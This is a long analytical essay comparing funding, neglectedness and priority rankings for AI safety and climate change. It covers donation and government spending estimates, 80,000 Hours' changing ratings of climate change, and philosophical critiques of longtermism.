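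The money is also concentrated in richer places. China accounted for 37% of it, and the least developed countries received $36 billion, under 2%.

### Counting the money for AI safety

No one has published a comparable count for AI safety. The main funders' own figures add up to about $550 million in donations in 2025. Around $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy and funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

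Published plans and estimates for AI safety donations in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. This includes $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Coefficient figure looks too high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, and that about half will go to global health charities. The other half must also fund animal welfare, scientific research and its other programmes. If Coefficient's AI safety grants stayed at $400 million, total donations in 2026 would be about $1.2 billion. A range of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion is reasonable, although some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another.

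Government spending is harder to estimate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), based on a database of 323 events in the field's history, lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The total is about $309 million, which would be $77 million a year if spread over four years. The essay's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is probably wrong, because its database contains $335 million of itemised grants from every source between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone appears to have given in 2025.

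Company safety teams are the largest gap. One rough count from 2025 lists about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, which seems low for companies of their size. At $600,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $54 million a year, excluding computing power. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), notes by a contractor who surveyed the field, describes xAI and DeepSeek as having almost no safety teams.

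Companies also do a lot of safety-related work as part of making products people will buy. Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers began as safety research and is now standard practice. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all such work as AI safety spending would raise the total enormously, much as counting every electric car raises the total for climate. Without it, the total is about $0.7 billion for 2025 and between $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion for 2026.

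About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to the same rough count. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The estimate for 2022 was 400, so the field grew by about 40% a year, though part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The count leaves out many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and it includes staff at some institutes who mostly work on other things.

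The usual tallies of AI safety work seem to miss much of the research and may leave out many academics. In an analysis that used a language model to sort papers by their abstracts, safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Only about 16% of the 2026 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Some of the others may be only loosely related to preventing a catastrophe.

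The contractor's notes describe an attempt in spring 2026 to count every organisation, worker and dollar in the field. MATS commissioned the count and had not published it when the notes appeared. Some people held senior positions at several organisations at once, and some organisations were hard to classify. One scholarship programme, for example, spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI and the rest on subjects such as biosecurity and climate change. Classification will become a bigger problem as more general charities take an interest in AI.

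### Choosing the right climate figure

Total climate finance in 2025 was about 2,900 times total AI safety spending. This ratio is a poor guide for donors because climate finance includes projects, such as solar farms, that banks would fund anyway.

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cutting emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving. Foundations gave $6 billion of this, according to Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks in the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, so the wide range comes from uncertainty about individual donors. Surabi Menon of ClimateWorks says in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) that the $6 billion was 30% more than in 2023, and that early signs suggest giving held steady or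 rose in 2025.

| Money for climate | Money for AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2025: $2,060 billion | All spending, 2025: $0.7 billion | About 2,900 |
| Grants and low-interest public loans, 2024: $185 billion | All spending, 2025: $0.7 billion | About 260 |
| Donations for cutting emissions, 2024: $11.7–18.4 billion | Donations, 2025: $0.55 billion | 21–33 |
| Donations for cutting emissions, 2024: $11.7–18.4 billion | Donations, 2026: $1.2–1.8 billion | 6.5–15 |
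| Foundation grants for cutting emissions, 2024: $6 billion | Donations, 2026: $1.2–1.8 billion | 3–5 |

Comparing donations with donations is fairer, but anyone who replaces $2 trillion with $15 billion in the formula must also lower *s*, because doubling climate donations would remove a much smaller share of the harm than doubling all climate finance. Suppose that doubling all climate finance would remove 30% of the harm from warming and doubling donations would remove 1%. Dividing each share by the money involved, a donated dollar would remove about 4.5 times as much harm as an average climate dollar. Changing the spending figure without lowering *s* would have given 134 times as much. The 30% and the 1% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

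Commercial investment may even make donations more valuable. Foundations gave $840 million to clean electricity in 2024, while investors put more than a thousand times as much into energy systems. Donors can add almost nothing by buying solar panels, but helping to pass a law that raises climate investment by 1% would move $20 billion. Similarly, a good AI safety rule would shape the far larger sums that companies spend on data centres. In both fields, a large industry can be a reason to fund advocacy and policy work, even though heavy spending only lowers a field's priority in the formula.

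How much the choice of ratio matters depends on the donor's view of scale. Ana, the invented donor, expects 40 million deaths from warming and 16 million from AI, so she thinks AI is 0.4 times as large a problem. With a ratio of 2,900 and equal solvability, her next dollar does 1,160 times as much good in AI safety. With a ratio of 6.5 to 15, it does only 2.6 to 6 times as much, and she would prefer climate if she thought AI safety was less than a sixth as solvable as climate change. A donor who cares only about existential catastrophe and accepts Ord's hundredfold gap between the two risks would still favour AI by a factor of 650 or more. For that donor, uncertainty about solvability matters far more than the choice of ratio.

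### Funding compared with need

Climate campaigners can reply that a problem is underfunded if it lacks the money to solve it, however much it already gets. Abraham and colleagues compare climate finance with published scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C by the end of the century. On average, these require $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030 for cutting emissions, about four times what the world spent in 2024. Even the cheapest scenario needs $6.2 trillion a year in the early 2030s. Spending would reach that level in 2033 if it grew at its average rate since 2019, but not until the early 2070s if it grew at 2.5%, their estimate of growth in climate finance as a whole in 2025. But falling prices may reduce the sum needed.

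The climate funding gap is strong evidence that governments should spend more. It is weaker evidence about the value of a donor's next dollar, because a donor with $10 million would close about 1/590,000 of it. The gap also depends on the 1.5 °C target, which the UN now expects the world to miss, and would be smaller under a 2 °C target. No equivalent estimate exists for AI safety, because nobody knows what solving the problem would require.

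The reply would be stronger if returns did not diminish until the need was met. Each dollar would then do the same amount of good, and the right comparison would be between the sums needed instead of the sums spent. If AI safety needed $20 billion a year (an invented figure), climate's need would be 390 times larger, and an equally large and equally solvable AI problem would still offer 390 times as much good per dollar. Assuming constant returns therefore weakens the case for AI a good deal compared with the ratio of 2,900, but doesn't reverse it.

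### Neglected work inside climate

A better objection is that averages hide enormous differences within climate work. Abraham and colleagues list the finance each sector received in 2024 alongside the UN Environment Programme's estimates of how much that sector could cut emissions by 2030. The ratio of the two is a crude index of neglect, not the cost of cutting a tonne of emissions.

| Sector | Finance for cutting emissions, 2024 | Possible cuts by 2030 (billion tonnes) | Finance per tonne of possible cuts |
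|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | $492 billion | 3.2 | $154 |
| Buildings | $359 billion | 3.2 | $112 |
| Energy | $952 billion | 12.2 | $78 |
| Industry | $28 billion | 4.4 | $6 |
| Farming, forests and other land use | $8 billion | 8.0 | $1 |

Farming and forests receive nearly 80 times less funding per tonne of possible emissions cuts than energy. A donor who found good projects there could make up much of the difference between climate and AI. These sectors are neglected partly because cutting methane from rice fields and cattle means working with huge numbers of small farmers, most of whom gain little from the change themselves. That makes the problem harder to solve, though probably not 80 times harder. Public money has been slow to move towards farming and forests. About 80% of public finance for clean energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which private investors already find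 worthwhile.

Adaptation in poor countries may be the strongest example of neglect within climate spending. International public climate finance to the least developed countries fell by 24% in 2024. Total development aid fell 23.3% in 2025 and will probably fall another 6.9% in 2026, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026). Climate finance may fall by less, because many donor countries have tried to protect it from these cuts. Foundations gave $870 million to adaptation in 2024, according to AgFunderNews' *‘Philanthropy can’t do it alone’ says Gates Foundation*. That is more than AI safety received from donors in 2025 but less than it will probably receive in 2026. Governments and development banks spend far more on adaptation than foundations do, but much of their money goes to countries that could pay for adaptation themselves. Private adaptation spending is also hard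 to track, so the true total is higher than the tracked $64 billion.

Supporters of advanced nuclear reactors and carbon dioxide removal similarly argue that their technologies may need public support before they can attract the kind of investment that solar now gets.

However, each of these areas covers only part of the climate problem, so its scale is smaller too. Work that receives 3% of the money and could prevent 3% of the harm is no more neglected than climate work as a whole. Under the formula, an area scores higher than the whole only when its share of the preventable harm exceeds its share of the money. Farming and forests seem to meet that condition on the figures above, and adaptation for the poorest people may well meet it too.

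AI safety research is just as uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three machine-learning conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, or understanding what happens inside AI systems. Only nine were about control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it. Much work on control appears outside these conferences, so the real imbalance is smaller. Still, a donor can't assume that an extra dollar does equal good anywhere in the field. The fairest comparison is between the best available project in each cause, and the totals are little help in making it.

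### Whether AI safety is still neglected

In 2026 AI risk featured in the UN Secretary-General's speeches and on front pages, but attention makes a problem less neglected only if it brings money or workers. The response to the July attack on Hugging Face shows how few specialists there still are. TNW reports that three of the outside investigators OpenAI brought in spent six days on its premises: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that infrastructure like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy and that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.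 Berger is not neutral, because Coefficient pays for much of this work, but the small number of investigators supports his account.

Donations to AI safety are growing faster than its workforce. In 2025 they were about $500,000 per full-time worker. If the workforce grows by another 40% in 2026, to about 1,540, they will be between $780,000 and $1.2 million per worker. Some of this money pays for computing power or for work in later years, and the headcount includes company and government staff whom donors don't pay. Still, one would expect donations to grow faster than the workforce if the field is short of experienced researchers rather than money.

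The rise in donations since 2025 has, by the formula, cut the value of the next donated dollar to between a third and a half of what it was. New evidence about the risk can offset that. For a sceptic whose estimate of the risk doubled after the July attack, from 0.1% to 0.2%, an extra dollar would be worth nearly as much as before if donations only doubled, and about a third less if they tripled. On either view, AI safety still receives far less than climate, but its advantage from being neglected is shrinking quickly.

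The gap in donations could shrink much further. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, though such pledges are not legally binding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion annually. If 5% of the annual giving went to AI safety, donations to the field would more than double from their 2026 level. If about 28% did, they would match the low estimate of donations for cutting emissions in 2024, and AI safety would no longer be the more neglected cause as measured by donations. Most of the money may go to health, education or climate instead, and some donors may decide that the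 good AI safety projects are already fully funded.

All of this depends on AI companies' share prices. TNW warns that if they fell, the budget for examining AI would shrink just as the case for examining it grew stronger. But the case could weaken if investors sold because AI progress had slowed, which would reduce the danger. It would be worse if prices fell for unrelated reasons, such as higher interest rates, while the technology kept improving. Donors to AI safety whose fortunes do not depend on AI would then be unusually valuable.

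## How effective altruist organisations have rated climate change

Some charities, funds and advice services in the effective altruism movement rank the world's problems for donors and people choosing jobs. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours has revised its rating of climate change several times since 2016, first up and then down.

### The score behind the 2016 rating

80,000 Hours' first profile of climate change concentrated on extreme warming. *New report* (2016) called the chance of very large temperature rises small but non-negligible, and reasoned that the harm would be so great that working on the problem might still be very valuable. 80,000 Hours already rated AI risk far above climate change. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, it then recommended only three areas outright: AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and research on priorities.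 It "sometimes recommended" the others, and rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, its lowest-rated area.

Ratios this large come from the scoring method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Each problem gets points for scale, neglectedness and solvability, on a logarithmic scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves, so the three scores add up to a total, and

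value of an extra worker ∝ 10^(total / 2)

A four-point lead means an extra worker does 100 times as much good, and a six-point lead means 1,000 times as much.

| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if people solved the problem | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 percentage point | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1 points | $100,000 or less | – |
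| 10 | 0.01 points | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001 points | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001 points | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001 points | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001 points | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001 points | $100 billion | 0.01% |

The scorer can also use other measures of scale, such as years of healthy life saved, and chooses whichever gives the problem the most points. A scale score of 14 can therefore also mean a billion healthy years saved annually.

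### A proposal to score climate at 24

The 2016 profile by 80,000 Hours gave climate change 2 points for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. It estimated world spending on the problem at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year but counted only a tenth of that, because much of the money would have been spent anyway, did not target extreme risks or went to poor projects. In October 2019 a critic on the movement's online forum proposed scores of 4 and 6 instead. With 14 for scale, the total came to 24, enough to make climate a "recommended" cause. The critic did not argue for changing the scale score, so the old total was presumably 20. The proposal therefore implied that an extra climate worker does 100 times as much good as 80,000 Hours thought.

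The critic argued about solvability using figures from Project Drawdown, a group that catalogues ways to cut emissions. The group had estimated that 80 of them would cost $29.6 trillion from 2020 to 2050. Together they would avoid about as much carbon dioxide as the world would emit over that period at 2018 rates. The world was then investing $463 billion a year. Doubling that for 30 years would add $13.9 trillion, or 47% of the cost. The critic cautiously scored this as solving 10% of the problem.

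The critic argued that 80,000 Hours should judge neglectedness by comparing spending with need. The UN had said that countries must increase their efforts three- to fivefold to limit warming to 1.5 °C, which suggested that extra money was far from reaching diminishing returns. The critic's first draft gave neglectedness 6 points. A revision 13 days later cut this to 4, a tenfold reduction on the logarithmic scale.

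The two new scores are based on different amounts of spending. The solvability score comes from doubling $463 billion, but a neglectedness score of 4 is for a problem that receives $1 billion. If $463 billion is the right figure, it should be used for both scores. Extending the scale below zero then gives a neglectedness score of about −1.3, and taking the full 47% for solvability gives 7.3 points. The sum is 14 − 1.3 + 7.3, or 20, which seems to be the original total.

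The disagreement therefore depended on neglectedness. The critic had a good argument that climate change is more solvable than 80,000 Hours had allowed, but it relied on counting all the spending, which makes climate change less neglected by a similar amount. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* had announced an earlier revision of the method, which limited neglectedness to money that people spend intending to solve the problem. That limit is harmless if the scorer counts the same spending for solvability, but the critic did not.

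One commenter also objected to the comparison with need. The commenter wrote that marginal decisions should depend on how much extra effort changes future temperatures, and that existing cost estimates made climate work hard to defend even against global health. The effect of extra effort is the right test, although those cost estimates were very uncertain.

### Up to the second tier and down again

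80,000 Hours ranked climate change ninth in its 2017–18 list, below factory farming and global health. Around 2020 it raised that rating, calling the reduction of extreme climate risks a "second-highest priority area", just below its top four. A staff member explained on the forum that, for people who give great weight to the long-term future, extreme warming was a higher priority than global health or factory farming. The staff member also said they needed to think more about what exactly had changed since the earlier list.

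The 2020 revision, *Climate change (extreme risks)* (Duda and Koehler, 2020), cited estimates that even if countries kept their Paris commitments, the world had a 50% chance of more than 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and a 10% chance of more than 4.7 °C. These estimates are much higher than later projections. Duda and Koehler thought that the more extreme scenarios might increase the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

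In May 2022, 80,000 Hours published a new profile that kept the label "recommended" but placed climate change below its highest priorities. It gave three main reasons: climate change seemed hundreds of times less likely than catastrophic pandemics to cause extinction directly, it already received over $640 billion a year, and its worst effects would come through other dangers, such as war, that people could work on directly.

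Under the old scoring method, the low risk of extinction reduces climate change's score far more than the rise in spending does. The increase from $463 billion to $640 billion takes only 0.3 points off neglectedness. But a scale score of 14 corresponds to an extinction risk of 1 in 100, and the profile's new figure for the indirect risk was 1 in 10,000, which scores 10. Measuring scale in healthy years of life lost gives a higher score. The most pessimistic annual figure that 80,000 Hours later cited was 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100. If each death means the loss of 30 healthy years, the total is about 100 million years, or 12 points. Even by this measure, the scale of the problem is about a tenth of what a score of 14 implies.

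The third reason is the weakest. In the forum discussion *Climate change problem profile*, a reader pointed out that essentially no serious researcher expects warming to cause extinction directly, and asked why reducing an upstream cause should matter less than fixing the dangers that result. 80,000 Hours later answered that it usually makes more sense to work on a danger itself than on its causes, particularly if the causes are already well funded. It conceded that climate work might be the more effective way to reduce the risk of a great-power war, but nobody had calculated which approach was better.

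### The October 2024 demotion

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top group of problems. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* placed it among "other pressing problems", beside global health, and promoted factory farming to the top group. Climate finance had nearly doubled from the figure in the 2022 profile, to $1.265 trillion a year. Projected warming had also fallen, and 80,000 Hours expected progress to continue.

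80,000 Hours cited projections of deaths to compare climate change with global health. The economist Daniel Bressler had estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1 °C of warming, but 9 million with 2.4 °C. Spread over 80 years, the first figure is about a million a year, close to the number tuberculosis kills, and the second is about a tenth of that. Bressler counted only deaths from heat. The case for treating the two problems as similar in size therefore depends partly on deaths he left out, such as those from floods, failed crops and unrest.

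Solvability counted in climate change's favour. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, compares climate change with other causes on the same three criteria and has argued that it is unusually tractable because emissions provide a clear measure of success. 80,000 Hours agreed, noting that British emissions per person had fallen by a third since 2007 and that German subsidies had helped to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours still judged that climate change's lower scale and neglectedness outweighed this advantage, but gave no scores that would let readers check this. According to the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, one person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation, which then settles on an official position.

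The 2024 article also answered a complaint that effective altruists had been making since at least April 2019, when a forum thread asked whether the movement should pay more attention to climate. The critic who proposed the score of 24 had objected that the method undervalues a cause that already has many workers but could still use many more. The critic was mostly describing what the world should do, whereas 80,000 Hours was advising individuals. It replied that the 100,000th person to work on a problem will probably achieve less than the 100th. It said that society should spend more on climate than it does, but that many people could do more good by working on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or factory farming.

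80,000 Hours added a warning from Johannes Ackva, a climate grantmaker. He said policies, technologies and emissions could be largely locked in within 10 to 15 years, so young people might reach the most productive part of their careers too late. This is a reasonable worry about climate careers but a poor reason to choose AI instead, because 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive as soon as 2030, which would leave a student even less time. The worry also doesn't apply to donors, whose money can pay for experienced people now.

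### Last of nine in 2026

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours merged its categories into a single ranking centred on AI, as it explained in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). In the list that the military affairs site Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, AI systems that seek power came first, then extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Climate change came ninth and last, after global health. 80,000 Hours considers even the problems near the bottom far more pressing than most problems people work on.

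80,000 Hours ranked climate change ninth on its list of problems as of March 2026, but this is weaker evidence about climate than the rank alone suggests. The organisation said then that it had stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI after deciding in April 2025 to focus on AGI, and that its views on them would come mainly from past research. Climate's position therefore reflects reasoning from 2024 more than anything learned since.

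Its neglectedness comparisons also need care because they depend on how broadly it defines each problem. In 2024 it said that climate received about 10 times as much money as biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. In 2026 it said that climate received 500 times as much as engineered pandemics. Most of the difference arose because it defined pandemic work more narrowly in 2026, while still counting household purchases of electric cars as climate spending. Its own framework includes a warning that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to rank above a broad one.

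AI risk has also become less neglected. 80,000 Hours once put AI safety funding at around $100 million a year, which scores 6 for neglectedness. Funding in 2026 is likely to be $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion, which scores about 3.6. By this measure, AI risk is still far more neglected than climate change, but no longer more neglected than a problem such as factory farming, which receives about $400 million a year.

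80,000 Hours says its ranking of problems depends most on its views about AGI, existential risk and future generations, and on its openness to very uncertain projects. If it gave these up, factory farming and global health would rise in the ranking. If it ignored future generations and animals but still expected AGI by about 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top. Climate change does not come first in any of the cases it describes, because global health problems do a similar amount of harm to people now alive and can be prevented more cheaply.

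### The best gifts within climate

A low rating for climate change as a cause reflects the value of typical extra work on it, and a good grantmaker can look for projects that are much better than typical. 80,000 Hours itself recommends the Climate Change Fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. That fund and Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, both favour policy advocacy and neglected technologies over paying directly for emissions cuts, because a new law or a cheaper technology can prevent far more emissions for the same money.

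In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours wrote that a $10 gift to the Founders Pledge fund could cut emissions by more than the 2 to 10 tonnes a person would save each year by halving their carbon footprint. That implies a cost below $1 to $5 a tonne. 80,000 Hours contrasted this with methods that cost $100 a tonne or more, possibly including tree planting.

Estimates this low depend on probabilities that nobody can observe. Suppose a charity spends $1 million campaigning for a law that would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions. If the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, it prevents a million tonnes in expectation, at $1 a tonne. If it raises the chance by only 0.1 points, the cost is $10 a tonne, and if the law would have passed a year later anyway, the cost may be several times higher again. Real estimates have the same problem, because a law's passing doesn't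 show how much one campaign contributed.

Even if the 80,000 Hours figure is ten times too optimistic, the fund would cut emissions for $10 to $50 a tonne, which is still better than a climate donation that costs $100 a tonne. Comparing the fund with AI safety is much harder, because no one can say how much an AI grant reduces risk, and a donor would also have to convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into deaths or existential risk.

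When choosing a career, personal fit may matter as much as the choice of problem. 80,000 Hours says that someone may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, a difference as large as the four-point change the forum critic proposed. Climate change's ninth-place ranking is therefore not enough reason for a talented energy lawyer to leave the field.

### Benjamin Todd's route to AI

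In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), adapted from his book, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd described how he came to rank AI first. He started with global health in 2009, after learning that a good charity could save a child's life for about $3,000, while American and British agencies would spend over $1 million to save one. He then looked for larger and more neglected problems, and found factory farming. Next he considered future generations. He argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because civilisation could recover from the second. This led him to look for the dangers most likely to end civilisation.

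Todd set climate change aside in that search, though many people would expect it to be the result. Like Halstead, he thought that rising crop yields and economic growth would outweigh even severe damage from warming. He wrote that 5 °C of warming would probably raise wheat yields in temperate regions by about 18% and lower maize yields near the equator by about 24%. These figures are of little help in judging whether warming would contribute to a major war, which would also interrupt the growth he assumes.

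He wrote about pandemics in 2014 and settled on AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than experts expected. His account leaves out the years when 80,000 Hours put climate in its second tier. He now thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more valuable than work on the best global health programmes, partly because it receives less than 1% as much investment. The funding gap alone would produce that ratio if the two problems were equally large and solvable. He thinks AI is the larger problem, so his estimate could hold even if AI risk were somewhat harder to solve. He admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure.

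Although he reached AI by thinking about future generations, his case does not depend entirely on them. He gives the example of Neel Nanda, who was sceptical of longtermism, decided that AGI was a real danger to people today, and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models.

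## The charge that putting AI first is a longtermist error

Many of the people who first ranked AI risk above climate change are longtermists, who treat improving the far future as a key moral priority, and critics often blame the ranking on that philosophy. Ord and fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill coined the term *longtermism*, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularized the idea. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves have also defended *strong longtermism*, which holds that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about our most important choices. A Salon essay (2022) calls the two versions "moderate" and "radical" and counts MacAskill's book as moderate. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary attacks both versions and complains that MacAskill defends the weaker one to the public and the stronger one to scholars.

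### The charge as an argument

Critics seldom set out their objection in steps, but it is roughly this:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive today.
2. Vast numbers of people could live in the future, and the world is better if they do.
3. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so it is far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors.
4. A climate disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is therefore a minor matter beside even a small chance that AI causes extinction.
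5. That conclusion is morally unacceptable.

Therefore at least one of the beliefs behind it is wrong, and nobody should use them to rank AI above climate change.

Some longtermists have written things very close to the conclusion that critics find unacceptable. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Émile Torres quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", describing a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres also quotes a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill. If 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving a million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶). By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as losing 100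 million lives, which is more than the Second World War killed.

Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that one argument for ranking AI first is bad. The ranking could still be right for other reasons, such as the danger to people alive today.

### Which belief each critic rejects

Torres rejects the idea that bringing new people into existence is as good as saving people who already exist, but does not object to caring about future generations, and distinguishes longtermism from ordinary long-term thinking. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 100 trillion people will be born. On Greaves and MacAskill's view, pressing either button is equally good, and Torres hopes that no reader would agree.

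The example is effective because the change in probability is tiny. On average, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save about 82 of the 8.2 billion people now alive, so almost all the benefit goes to people who may never be born. A button that cut the risk by a whole percentage point would save an average of 82 million living people, so it would be worth pressing whatever one thinks about the unborn.

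Torres's position is close to the *intuition of neutrality*, which Crary describes as the view that the quality of people's lives matters morally and the number of people does not. MacAskill argues against it in his book. Most people think it would be bad to create someone whose life is nothing but suffering, so it seems odd that creating someone with a very good life should have no moral value.

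Neutrality can also weaken the case for acting on climate. Energy policy affects who meets whom and so, over a century or more, who is born. If a policy can harm only people who would have existed anyway, then burning coal today harms nobody living in 2150, since a cooler world would contain different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A critic can avoid it by comparing how well people live in each future, whoever they are. This approach counts climate damage in 2150 in full but gives no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. That position is coherent, but it needs more defence than critics of longtermism usually give it.

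Crary thinks the whole debate about neutrality is a mistake. Longtermists assume that someone can measure wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe" and add it up across countries and centuries. In her view, this method hides the unjust relationships that people must understand before they can judge what is right. She therefore also rejects the milder proposal of Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment, and suggests that helping people out of poverty is about as likely to improve the future as almost anything else. Crary replies that his approach also fails to explain why people are poor.

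If Crary is right, her argument refutes both longtermism and the claim that climate change should come first because it will kill more people, since both add up harms across countries and decades. Her approach can show that a government has wronged particular groups of people, but it's much less clear how it would help a finance minister choose between flood defences and inspectors for AI laboratories.

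Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the influence of longtermism more than to any single premise. They argue that research on existential risk relies too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, a commitment to maximising total wellbeing and a belief in transforming humanity through technology. Because few people hold all of those views, Cremer and Kemp want the field to define its dangers in ways that people with other values can accept. Kemp later led the *Climate Endgame* article, so he clearly takes extreme risks seriously.

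### What MacAskill and Ord say in reply

Crary writes that longtermist reasoning would justify almost any means of preventing extinction, including steps that killed millions. MacAskill answers this kind of worry in his book, writing that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even to bring about the best outcome, and that in practice calculations which seem to justify such harm are almost never correct. He also accepts that people may have special obligations to those around them. The rule against harm is a sensible limit, but it depends on longtermists following it even when their calculations favor breaking it.

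In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that people can care about existential risk without being longtermists. A catastrophe would kill people alive today or ruin their lives, and allowing it to happen would betray earlier generations who worked for a future they would not see.

Both philosophers support action on climate change. Ord recommended more research on extreme warming and on feedbacks from clouds and permafrost, more money for clean energy, research on safe ways of cooling the planet, and an American return to the Paris Agreement. MacAskill thinks innovation in clean energy is so reliably good that he uses it as a benchmark for judging other longtermist projects. He also wants people to leave easily mined coal in the ground, partly because survivors of a collapse might need it to rebuild.

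Crary finds their proposals inadequate because they fit within the existing economic system, and she believes that serious climate action requires new values and major social change. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she calls his talk of systemic change empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities. She also finds his guess that some people would survive 15 °C of warming chillingly casual. The dispute is partly about how to solve the climate problem, and it would exist even if nobody had ever worried about AI.

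The replies correct one part of the charge. If 100 trillion people are yet to be born, even Halstead's 1 in 100,000 risk of existential catastrophe from warming means an expected loss of a billion lives. Strong longtermists should therefore care a great deal about climate change, possibly more than critics who count only this century's deaths. They would still put AI first if they thought its existential risk was much larger.

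Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. Crary's sharpest question is why that makes it less urgent. It doesn't if the indirect effect is large. But Ord put the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. To match AI, the indirect effects of warming would have to account for about 60% of all existential risk, including some of the risk from AI.

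### Climate change is already killing people

Leah Stokes objects that warming is already killing people while the AI threat is hypothetical, an argument that does not depend on any view about future generations. Harlan reported that she called climate change an existential threat and complained in September 2026 that AI was taking up all our attention. She pointed to that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and to a disastrous ice collapse in Nepal.

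She is right about the deaths. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of research on climate and health, reported in 2025 that heat killed an average of about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Many of them would have died even without global warming. A 2021 study of 43 countries by Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and her colleagues attributed 37% of heat deaths to human-caused warming. If that share holds worldwide, warming now causes around 200,000 heat deaths a year. This figure does not subtract the deaths from cold that milder winters prevent.

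Her argument, however, conflates the claim that warming kills people with the claim that it could end humanity. Heatwaves show only the first, and if "existential" strictly means threatening humanity's survival, the existential threat from climate change is hypothetical too.

Much of the benefit of climate work also lies in the future, because cutting emissions this year will barely change the temperature of next summer's heatwaves and does most of its good over the following decades. If the aim is to help people dying now, Stokes's argument favours heat warnings, cooled shelters and flood defences over emissions cuts. Closing coal plants is an important exception, because cleaner air saves lives almost at once. The Lancet Countdown attributes about 2.5 million deaths a year to air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

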